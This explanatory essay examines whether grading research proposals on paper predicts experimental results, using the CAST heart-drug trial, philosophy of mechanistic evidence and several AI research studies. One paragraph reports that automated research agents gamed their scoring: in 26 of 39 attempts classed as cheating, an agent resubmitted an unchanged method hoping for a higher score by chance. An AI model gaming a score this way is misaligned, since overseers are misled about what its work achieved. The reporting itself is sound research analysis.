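The best-known medical example is the use of drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) quotes the philosopher Jeremy Howick's account of the reasoning. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. The damaged heart may then produce extra beats, in which the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, contracts before it has filled. These beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that soon kills the patient unless an electric shock stops it. Population studies had linked between 25% and 50% of sudden cardiac deaths to rhythm disturbances. Several drugs suppressed extra beats, so doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would prevent deaths.

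Each step was reasonable, and doctors could see on a heart monitor that the drugs were working. Hospitals had started to monitor and treat extra beats in the late 1960s. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, a review of research on these beats, this treatment continued for two decades without empirical evidence.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 at 27 centres. Its patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. The investigators first gave each patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to see whether any suppressed the extra beats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that a drug did so in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by the end of March 1989. The investigators then randomly assigned those 1,727 to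 the active drug or a placebo. They had therefore confirmed, for every patient in the comparison, that the drug suppressed the extra beats, as the mechanism required.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) summarises, included a few more patients and deaths:

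| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disturbance of heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| **All causes** | **63 (8.3%)** | **26 (3.5%)** |

This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were of the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators knew that doctors should stop prescribing the drugs to such patients, even though they could not explain how the drugs had killed people. The later results for moricizine were also negative.

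Howick takes the case as a warning against relying on mechanisms that doctors only partly understand. Leefmann also presents a different reading by the philosopher Bennett Holman, who puts much of the blame on the drug industry. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturers held a conference to decide whether studies for approval had to count deaths or could count extra beats instead. Holman says most speakers favoured the industry's position and the chair discouraged criticism. The FDA accepted extra beats as the measure, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing them did not guarantee a benefit.

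If Holman is right, the mechanism seemed more secure than it was partly because companies had promoted agreement about it. That makes CAST a less pure example of how reasoning from mechanisms goes wrong, but it makes the case more like rubric grading. The approval studies were well suited to testing whether the drugs suppressed extra beats, but they could not establish whether the drugs saved lives. The regulator accepted suppression, which was easier to measure, in place of survival.

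The trial's result also has limits. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended it from people who had recently had heart attacks to people with many other heart conditions. CAST is also famous because it turned out badly, so it doesn't show how often plausible treatments fail. Other well-known failures have the same limitation. The clinical pharmacologist Jeffrey Aronson recalls that Benjamin Spock advised parents to lay babies face down, reasoning that a baby on its back might inhale its own vomit. Parents followed the advice until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs. Such cases do show that experts can believe in a mechanism for years even when it predicts outcomes poorly.

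### AI and illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, extend the worry to science that relies on AI. They describe several roles that scientists imagine for AI, including an "Oracle" that reads the literature and generates hypotheses, and an "Arbiter" that judges the merit of papers and grant proposals. Rubric-graded AI proposals combine these two roles. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who trust AI to make up for their own limitations may come to believe they understand more than they do.

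One form of this mistake is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand why something happens. The illusion is stronger for explanations than for facts or procedures. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people felt they understood a phenomenon better after learning only that scientists understood it. In other experiments, people who looked up explanations online mistook access to the information for their own knowledge. A scientist who reads a fluent account of a mechanism from an AI system could make the same mistake, and a high rubric score might strengthen it.

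Messeri and Crockett also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit their AI tools. A third, the illusion of objectivity, is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, when it reflects the standpoints of its training data and developers. Both could arise when similar models write and grade proposals, as in the training method of Goel and colleagues, because the models will probably rate the same accounts as plausible. A field that screened its ideas this way might produce many similar hypotheses. Messeri and Crockett fear a period in which "we produce more but understand less".

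Their article bases its argument on other people's experiments, many of which tested laypeople or students. They expect the problem to persist and perhaps worsen as AI improves, because people will trust more convincing tools more. This explanation is itself a plausible mechanism that the article does not test on working scientists. The argument also does not imply that hypotheses from AI are more often false. A hypothesis can be correct even if the person approving it barely understands it, and an experiment would still confirm it. The argument is strongest when the score is the last check before people act.

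### When a mechanism counts as evidence

Few philosophers of medicine take this argument so far as to give mechanisms no evidential weight. The dispute is mostly with evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks randomised trials above other evidence and puts reasoning from mechanisms near the bottom. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* quotes a passage in which the movement's founders play down "pathophysiologic rationale", or reasoning from how a disease works, as *sufficient* grounds for a clinical decision. That still leaves it some role alongside other evidence.

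Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences typically takes both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that explains the difference. A correlation alone might have some other cause. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds their thesis ambiguous and defends two weaker versions while rejecting the stronger ones. Howick, in *Exposing the Vanities-and a Qualified Defense-of Mechanistic Reasoning*, denies that scientists need a mechanism when they have high-quality controlled studies, but accepts that reasoning from a mechanism can count as evidence under the right conditions.

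*Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010), which Howick wrote with Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson, sets out those conditions. The chain of inference from treatment to outcome must have no gaps, and the reasoning must allow for complexity, such as other processes the treatment might set off. Howick adds elsewhere that researchers need to know enough about a mechanism to predict how it will respond to a new treatment. The reasoning behind the heart drugs fails this test, because nobody knew what else the drugs would do to a damaged heart.

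The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that researchers in biology can often meet such conditions. Auker‐Howlett and Wilde (2019), in *Reinforced reasoning in medicine*, quote her view that accounts of mechanisms are typically incomplete but give "an illusion of a complete, often linear, narrative". Her example is hormone replacement therapy. Researchers had strong evidence that oestrogens affect fats in the blood, and wrongly predicted from this that the therapy would reduce deaths from heart disease. Solomon would use mechanisms to propose treatments, and then use trials to judge those treatments. On her view, a good mechanism is a reason to run an experiment but not to expect a particular result. That fits the modest defence of rubric grading, in which a score only helps people decide what to look at next.

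Auker‐Howlett and Wilde reply that Solomon's objection applies only to mechanisms considered alone. Evidence of a mechanism helps show that a correlation is causal, and the correlation shows the overall effect of all the processes involved, including hidden ones. They borrow a comparison with reinforced concrete, in which steel resists tension and concrete resists compression.

Auker-Howlett and Wilde use the example of treating hepatitis C with interferon, a protein that helps the body fight viruses. Interferon leaves the body so quickly that even with three doses a week, patients went two days a week without a useful amount of it, while the virus kept multiplying fast. Attaching a polymer to the protein makes it last longer, and researchers had good evidence of how this happens. Auker-Howlett and Wilde argue that this evidence, combined with results from clinical studies, helped justify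 switching to the modified drug.

Some researchers blame well-known failures on too little attention to mechanisms. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* attributes the poor record of existing drugs against the disease partly to weak evidence about how they were supposed to work and partly to the testing of too many hypotheses. This is compatible with the lesson of CAST, since in both cases researchers relied on an idea of how a drug would work without enough evidence for it.

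### Evidence of a mechanism and a story about one

The two sides agree more than they seem to, because they are often discussing different things. Auker-Howlett and Wilde point out that mechanistic reasoning, as they define it, requires evidence of the mechanism and not just a "psychologically compelling" story. Russo, Williamson and Howick defend the use of such evidence, while the psychological experiments mostly concern how people respond to the story. An untested mechanism in a proposal can be an excellent story without any of the evidence the philosophers require.

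Suppose that experiments raise the probability of three of the five links in the example at the start of this section from 0.8 to 0.99 each. The probability of the whole chain then rises from 0.33 to 0.62. Describing the same three links more fluently, or in more molecular detail, leaves it at 0.33 or lowers it. A rubric item that requires only a clear and detailed mechanism will give the same credit for the better description as for the experiments.

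Asking for evidence helps only if the grader checks it for each link in the mechanism. Before CAST, doctors had seen that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats and knew that people with extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. A lenient grader could have counted either observation as evidence for the mechanism. But neither observation showed whether suppressing the beats would prevent deaths, which the whole treatment depended on. Where an observation was made also matters, since support from mice did not carry over to human organoids in the liver study.

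Even a causal chain with evidence for every link can mislead, because a treatment may also act in ways that the chain leaves out. Extra heartbeats might cause some sudden deaths, and the drugs might have prevented those deaths while causing a larger number in another way. Only a study that measures the final outcome can show whether a treatment does more good than harm.

Graders can't reasonably expect a proposal to show that every link and the final outcome are already known, because then nobody would need to do the research. They can still ask which links someone has observed and whether the proposed experiment tests one that nobody has. A 1986 proposal to measure again how well flecainide suppresses extra beats could have included a detailed account of the whole mechanism and a careful measurement plan, but the experiment would have tested the only link that was already established.

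## Whether scores given before an experiment predict its result

Defenders and critics of grading proposals on paper disagree about whether the scores predict experimental results. Researchers can test this by scoring a set of proposals, carrying them out, and checking whether the higher-scoring ones did better. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this with 43 proposals, which took participants about 4,400 hours of work.

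The proposals came from an earlier experiment, which Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) describe in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, to write one research idea each. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, wrote ideas on the same seven topics, such as reducing social bias and improving factual accuracy. All the ideas concerned prompting, or how to better word or sequence the instructions given to a language model. Each idea was a full proposal, following a template with a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan.

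A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style. In a small check, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine reviewers, who did not know the source of any proposal, scored them from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. The AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty, and the human ones averaged 4.84. The reviewers used scales with written definitions rather than a checklist, so their scoring closely resembles rubric grading but is not identical to it.

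### Forty-three proposals, before and after

In the later study, Si and colleagues asked participants which topics they preferred, then randomly assigned each of them an AI or a human idea from those topics. Twenty-four people got an AI idea and 19 got a human one. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and report the results in a four-page paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. On average they spent 94 hours on an AI idea and 113 on a human one. A new group of 58 reviewers, who again didn't know which ideas came from AI, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, four or five for each.

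| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, after execution | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, after execution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Effectiveness matters most here, because the first reviewers were forecasting it and the second group could look at the results. The AI ideas lost almost two points, while the human ideas lost almost nothing. On the second group's form, a 3 means the method was mostly ineffective and a 5 means the results were mixed, and the average AI idea scored between the two. Stricter reviewing in the second group can't explain the difference, because the same people reviewed both kinds of project. Careless work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain it either, because reviewers rated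 the two groups of projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.42 for AI, 6.48 for human) and gave their code the same average mark.

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas scored higher after execution, but when each idea counts once, differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27 for effectiveness), so they don't establish that the AI ideas were worse. Most of the differences become significant when every review counts separately, but this method is weaker because five reviews of one failed project are mostly evidence about one project. The safest reading is that reviewers of the written proposals scored the AI ideas more than a point higher, and that this advantage disappeared once reviewers could see results.

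Scores can be too high on average and still rank proposals correctly. If every AI idea had lost exactly 1.88 points after execution, the ideas that looked best on paper would still have been the best. Goel and colleagues need only a correct ranking when they ask that scores be "directionally correct". The correlation between each idea's score on paper and its score after execution is therefore more informative than the fall in the average. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For the overall score, it was −0.09 and 0.16, respectively. For excitement among AI ideas, it was −0.32, meaning that ideas reviewers found more exciting on paper tended to receive lower excitement scores after execution.

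With so few projects, these correlations are imprecise. A rough 95% interval around the 0.17 runs from −0.25 to 0.54, so the score could be useless or fairly useful. The interval around −0.32 also includes zero. Disagreement among reviewers weakens the correlations too. If random differences between reviewers made up half the variation in the scores on each occasion, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.2.

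Reviewers of the written proposals often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of proposals, and checked those picks against the other group's scores. The two groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gave 71.9% for finished papers about language models at a 2024 machine-learning conference. The best AI judge tested matched the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, and one widely used automatic reviewer did worse than chance. A score that barely predicts another reviewer's score for the same document is unlikely to predict an experiment's result. A checklist would probably raise agreement, as the results from *Idea2Plan* suggest, but graders can agree perfectly on what a proposal contains without knowing whether it will work.

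### What the reviewers had assumed

The written comments partly explain the fall. Many of the first reviewers scored ideas on the assumption that the method would work, without forecasting whether it would. One reviewed an AI idea called Conceptual Pivot Prompting, which tries to reduce social bias by having the model reason through analogies. The reviewer wrote that its merit was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out", and that it would make a solid paper if they succeeded but might not make a paper at all if they failed. A reviewer of another idea was excited about it, provided that it showed large improvements over existing methods. These comments are sensible, but a score from 1 to 10 cannot record the conditions attached to it.

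Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the ideas worked. One gave a low overall score to an AI idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks because it did little better than simply asking the model to be empathetic, which nobody could have known from the proposal. Reviewers also criticized weak baselines (the existing methods against which a new one competes), missing analyses, high computing costs and unusual metrics. These weaknesses could have been found in the proposals, but the first reviewers had mostly overlooked them. Si and colleagues found that comments on proposals rarely went into the details of experimental design, while comments on executed projects often did. On this evidence, the gap between scores before and after execution comes partly from results that no reader could have known and partly from flaws that a more careful reader might have caught.

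Some attractive details also turned out to be impossible or too expensive. In an AI idea called Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, native speakers and cultural experts were to rate the model's answers, which a reviewer called a potential major contribution. The person who carried out the project replaced the human raters with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the substitution. Six of the 24 AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, while none of the human ideas did. A dataset named in another AI idea does not exist. The lost human evaluations explain little of the overall result, since the drop in effectiveness for AI ideas went from 1.88 to 1.92 when Si and colleagues removed those six ideas from the analysis.

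The study shows that scores given to written proposals were poor guides to results, but it can't show which part of the proposals misled reviewers. The template asked for a motivation, where authors explain why their method should work, but reviewers didn't score that explanation separately. A persuasive causal explanation may have raised the AI ideas' scores, but so may the ambitious experiment plans or the extra length (1,186 words on average in the 2024 study, against 902 for the human ideas).

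The result also rests on a narrow base of prompting projects. These take little money or time, and their success often depends on quirks of a particular model that no theory predicts. Reviewers might do better in a field with firmer theory, such as mechanical engineering. The AI ideas came from a model that is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how good AI ideas are in late 2026. It is better evidence about reviewers, because people have not changed since 2024, and a model that writes better could make their task harder. Only 43 of the 66 people who signed up finished. According to Si and colleagues, one stopped because the assigned idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest left for personal reasons.

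### How much selection could explain

When people choose things for their high scores, the scores usually fall when those things are scored again, even if fluent writing has fooled nobody. This is because a high score reflects partly quality and partly luck, and the luck does not repeat.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a proposal's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus an independent error, that both follow a bell curve, and that $s$ and $q$ measure distance from the average. Then the expected quality of a proposal with score $s$ is

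$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\; s$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the spread of quality and $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the errors. If the two spreads are equal, the fraction is one half, and a proposal that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point above in quality. If the errors have twice the spread of quality, the fraction is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, and the same proposal is only 0.4 above. These numbers are an illustration. Nobody has measured the two spreads for research proposals.

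The AI ideas were selected from a much larger pool than the human ideas. For each topic, the system of Si and colleagues wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the fuller proposals in pairs over five rounds, and the team took those with the most wins. For a second set of AI ideas, one of the researchers picked the best by hand, and 32 of the 49 picks differed from the model's. On average, about one distinct idea in 28 was selected. The human writers submitted one idea each. Thirty-seven of the 49 had thought of theirs on the spot, and the writers typically ranked their idea around the top 43% of their own past ideas, so these were ordinary work.

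Selection by the ranking model probably explains little of the fall in scores. Human reviewers gave those scores, so picking ideas that the model overrated would inflate the scores only to the extent that the reviewers overrated the same features. The model agreed with the reviewers only slightly more often than chance, which suggests that they shared few of these errors. The researcher who picked the second set is more likely than the model to have shared the reviewers' tastes.

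Luck in which ideas were carried out is easier to see in the data. The 24 executed AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the full sets of 49 AI ideas averaged 5.48 (the model's picks) and 5.57 (the researcher's picks). The 19 executed human ideas had averaged 4.83, below the 5.10 for all 49. Since the team assigned ideas at random, chance probably produced much of these differences. If it produced all of them, and none reflected quality, one would expect the AI ideas to fall by about 0.5 and the human ideas to rise by about 0.3 the next time anyone scored them. That would account for around 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which the AI ideas fell further than the human ideas. About one point would remain, which is still a large gap on this scale.

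By the same arithmetic, a noisy score can still help a laboratory choose what to test, provided that nobody reads it as a forecast. If scoring errors are as large as the spread of quality, the highest-scoring of 200 proposals will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 2.7 for a perfect judge. If the errors are twice as large, it will still be about 1.2 above. Its score will then exaggerate its distance above the mean by a factor of five, but on average it will be much better than a proposal picked at random. This benefit disappears as the correlation between scores and results approaches zero, and the execution study cannot rule out that the correlation is zero.

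### AI ideas that worked

Defenders of grading proposals on paper can reasonably cite the many AI ideas that have succeeded in tests. Google's co-scientist is the best-known case. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that rank hypotheses in a tournament and use the patterns of wins and losses to write better ones. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the system suggested existing drugs that might stop the cancer cells from multiplying. Some, such as binimetinib, already had laboratory evidence behind them, while others, such as KIRA6, were new suggestions for the disease. Scientists reviewed the list and chose which drugs to test, and Gottweis and colleagues report that candidates inhibited the cancer cells at doses a patient could realistically receive.

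These successes came from the machine ranking and human choice combined. To show that the ranking predicted results, the scientists would also have had to test drugs from the bottom of the list and find that they did worse. The numbers in the liver study are too small to compare the system (two successes out of three) with the scientist (none out of two).

The bacterial test of the same system is easier to judge in one respect, because the answer was already known. A research group had spent about ten years studying cf-PICIs, genetic elements that build their own protein shells and turn up in many species of bacteria. The group had worked out how the elements spread so widely but had not published the finding. Asked for an explanation, the co-scientist took two days to propose that the elements attach to the tails of many different phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and so reach new hosts.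 The group's experiments had already shown this mechanism to be right, although it was untested as far as the system was concerned. However, the scientists had picked a question with a known and interesting answer, and one correct hypothesis doesn't show how many equally convincing ones would have been wrong.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence that designed proteins bound all five of their targets in the laboratory. According to *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*, by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates. The laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a model built for protein design, reported 19%, although on different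 tests.

The model succeeded much more often when it started from proteins that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new sequences still bound. In a similar test on fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 new sequences still bound.

An 11% hit rate is an achievement, but about nine in ten designs still failed after passing a screen. Whether that matters depends on the cost of a test. If every design had the same independent chance of success, a laboratory that tried about 26 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one hit. A plausible design is well worth having for a team that can test hundreds of proteins at once, but it would be a poor basis for a clinical trial. A protein design also differs from a proposal. It states what to make, and the laboratory result shows whether the protein binds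 but not whether the designer was right about why it should.

### Results from ideas that machines carry out

Researchers can test more proposals in machine learning, because AI agents can now run experiments as well as propose them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and flattery. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea, and Chen and colleagues implemented every idea they accepted.

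On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. The scoring rule was harsh, since a method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark. But experienced people had proposed these ideas as worth trying, so humans also write convincing proposals that fail.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a result and the human researchers could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards for the reason already given. In 26 of the 39 attempts that the team classed as cheating, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Still, the improvement was not just luck, because the top method for each behaviour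 also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

The agents won by testing many ideas and keeping those that worked, so their success supports running experiments but is little evidence about grading on paper. But before each experiment, the agent also had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it, and the system froze the text before any result came in. This produced 1,601 proposals with measured outcomes. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the complexity of each proposed method from 1 to 100. More complex methods got better results overall, but mainly because the agents' methods grew both better and more complex over time. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the link weakened or reversed, so a grader who rewarded elaborate proposals would have gained little or nothing.

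Novelty predicted results no more reliably. In two extra runs, agents could test only ideas that an AI judge rated as sufficiently new. The winning methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour, the novel method was much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing flattery.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, also had machines carry out ideas on two tasks. In the first, three leading models each proposed 500 changes to an algorithm for training a small language model in mathematics, working over ten rounds and drawing on earlier results. The best change raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. In the second, which was to train a small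 model as fast as possible, the models' changes cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with a human record of 2.1 minutes.

The average results were much worse than the best ones. On the mathematics task, ideas for new algorithms, as opposed to adjustments of existing settings, averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on the model that proposed them, so the typical idea made the algorithm slightly worse. Results on the speed task were similar. Carrying out a single idea because it sounded right would probably have worsened performance, although the same models' ideas easily beat the baseline once there was a way to find the good ones.

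Two of the ideas illustrate how hard it would have been to predict the results by reading the proposals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed using the attention weights of the model being trained to identify which words in a problem had contributed most to a correct answer, then strengthening the learning from those words. This idea has a clear causal logic, but it scored 45.2%, below the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also proposed imitating human working memory by keeping a running store of mathematical facts. That sounds more like a loose analogy than a mechanism, but it scored 58.0%. These two examples were hand-picked and prove nothing about ideas in general.

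Carrying out an idea doesn't settle whether its mechanism is right, either. A third proposal from the same model scored 64.0%. It adjusted the difficulty of the training problems according to recent performance and adopted settings that had worked well in earlier rounds. The settings may account for most of the result. A good proposal would have included a run with the same settings but without the change in difficulty, which is needed to distinguish the two effects.

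A run can also fail because of the code, so a failure isn't always evidence of a bad idea. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for its own ideas on the mathematics task, 84% of them ran and gave a valid result. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Claude's ideas, only 42% did. Si and colleagues had people carry out the proposals in the earlier study partly to avoid this problem, and checked how closely they followed them.

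### Forecasting results directly

The scores discussed so far are general judgements of quality, but graders could instead be asked to predict an experiment's result. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues drew 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, too recently for the models they tested to have learned the answers. Each question describes an experiment's setup and asks for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a written explanation or a number. The 15 models were right between 14% and 26% of the time, and human experts were right about 20% of the time.

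Those models included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced them, so the current figure may well be higher. The questions are also harder than most decisions a grader faces. A person who can't predict a reaction's exact yield may still know which of two proposals is more likely to work.

Sehwag and colleagues asked experts and models how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts' predictions were right about 5% of the time when they considered prediction infeasible and about 80% of the time when they considered it feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time, even on questions that they rated highly predictable and answered with great confidence. The experts could therefore tell which of their forecasts were likely to be reliable, which their average accuracy doesn't show. This information is lost when a form requires every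 reviewer to enter a score. That happened in the execution study, where reviewers wrote that the outcome was hard to predict and then entered a number.

If the experts averaged 20% accuracy overall, at most a quarter of their answers can have come from the group where they were right 80% of the time. In that group, established principles more or less determined the answer, so experiments were least needed there. A proposal built on a new and untested mechanism will usually fall outside that group.

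Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but models usually did worse when they wrote their own background before answering, because it often included irrelevant details or misleading assumptions. The second finding is some reason to doubt that an AI judge would forecast better after reading a long causal account from a similar model, although Sehwag and colleagues did not test that.

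Forecasters might improve with training. Si and colleagues suggest training models on papers with known results to predict whether an idea will work, citing 2025 work by Wen and others as an example. Chen and colleagues want something similar, so that automated researchers can save long and expensive experiments for the most promising ideas. Published papers contain few failures, so the logs of automated experiments, which record every attempt, may be a better source of training data.

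### A study that would settle the question

The evidence lacks a study that carries out proposals from the whole range of scores. The co-scientist's users and OpenAI tested candidates that had already passed a screen, so nobody knows how the rejected ones would have done. Researchers would need to score a large set of proposals with an ordinary rubric, ask experts for separate forecasts, and then randomly choose high, middle and low scorers to test. The experimenters should not know the scores. Two teams should independently test some of the proposals, so that researchers can tell whether a failure came from the idea or its execution.

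A study that could reliably test whether scores predict results would need to be several times the size of the existing execution study. By the usual calculation, about 85 projects give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between score and result, and a correlation of 0.2 takes about 194. The execution study took 103 hours per project, so 194 projects would take about 20,000 hours of skilled work. AI agents could do much of that work in machine learning, but in medicine it would take years.

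To test mechanisms in particular, the study should include in each project an experiment that distinguishes the proposed mechanism from other explanations. Researchers could then record whether the mechanism was right separately from whether the method worked. Graders should also see each plan in one of two versions, with the mechanism explained either in a couple of plain sentences or at length. Because both versions would describe the same experiments, with the same results, any difference in scores would come from how the mechanism was written up.

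Part of this could start now without new experiments. Si and colleagues have released the ideas their system carried out, along with the results, and Chen's team has its 1,601 frozen papers. Someone could have graders score these with a rubric without seeing the outcomes, then compare ideas from the same round, since later ideas could draw on earlier results.

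## Whether human and AI graders can recognise an unsound proposal

A grader who can't predict an experiment's result may still notice a fault in its design, such as a missing control. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges notice such faults. The team started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, and selected papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores for soundness. They kept the 641 with high soundness scores and the 458 with low ones, and dropped those in between, so the remaining cases should have been relatively easy to judge.

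A language model then turned each paper back into a proposal by copying the hypothesis and planned experiments almost word for word and leaving out the results. Other models checked the copy against the paper. One low-scoring proposal is to use the absolute value of a number at a certain step inside a neural network. The claimed mechanism is that this preserves information from negative inputs, which the usual method discards, and so gives the network more "individualized" representations. All three planned experiments use a collection of handwritten digits that ordinary networks already classify almost perfectly. The only check on individualisation is to compare pictures of the network's internal activity by eye, so the author could carry out the whole plan without learning whether the mechanism is real.

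### Approving most of what they read

Ho and colleagues gave the hypotheses and experiments to 12 models and asked each model to write a justification and then rate the soundness as high or low. If the reviewers' scores are taken as correct, the models on average approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. In a second, stricter prompt, the researchers told the models to choose "low" unless the plan clearly showed strong rigour, and to prefer "low" when information was incomplete. The models then approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but their approval of sound proposals also fell, to 36.2%.

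| Model | Unsound approved, standard prompt | Sound approved, standard prompt | Unsound approved, strict prompt | Sound approved, strict prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
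| **Average of all 12** | **74.0%** | **91.8%** | **19.9%** | **36.2%** |

GPT-5.4 made the fewest false approvals under the standard prompt but rejected all 1,099 proposals under the strict one. A short plan always leaves something out, so a literal reading of the strict prompt's instruction about incomplete information could justify rejecting any proposal.

These rates would make either prompt a poor filter. About 42% of the proposals in the collection are unsound. Among those that the average model approves, 37% are unsound under the standard prompt and 28% under the strict one. A laboratory that used the strict prompt would also discard nearly two-thirds of its sound proposals.

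### Why a stricter prompt changes little

A simple model of judging explains why both rates fell together. Suppose that a judge forms an impression of how sound each proposal is and approves those above some threshold. Impressions of sound proposals and of unsound ones each follow a bell curve, with the same spread, but the curve for sound proposals sits further to the right. The distance between the two curves, measured in spreads, is

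$$d = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of sound proposals that the judge approves, $F$ is the share of unsound ones, and $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. A stricter prompt raises the threshold, which lowers both $H$ and $F$. It does nothing to $d$ unless it also makes the judge read differently.

Applied to the average rates, the formula gives a $d$ of about 0.75 for the standard prompt and 0.49 for the strict one. These figures are rough because the rates are averaged across 12 different judges, but they don't suggest that the strict prompt helped the models tell sound proposals from unsound ones. A judge comparing one sound and one unsound proposal side by side would pick the sound one about 70% of the time with a $d$ of 0.75, and about 64% of the time with a $d$ of 0.49.

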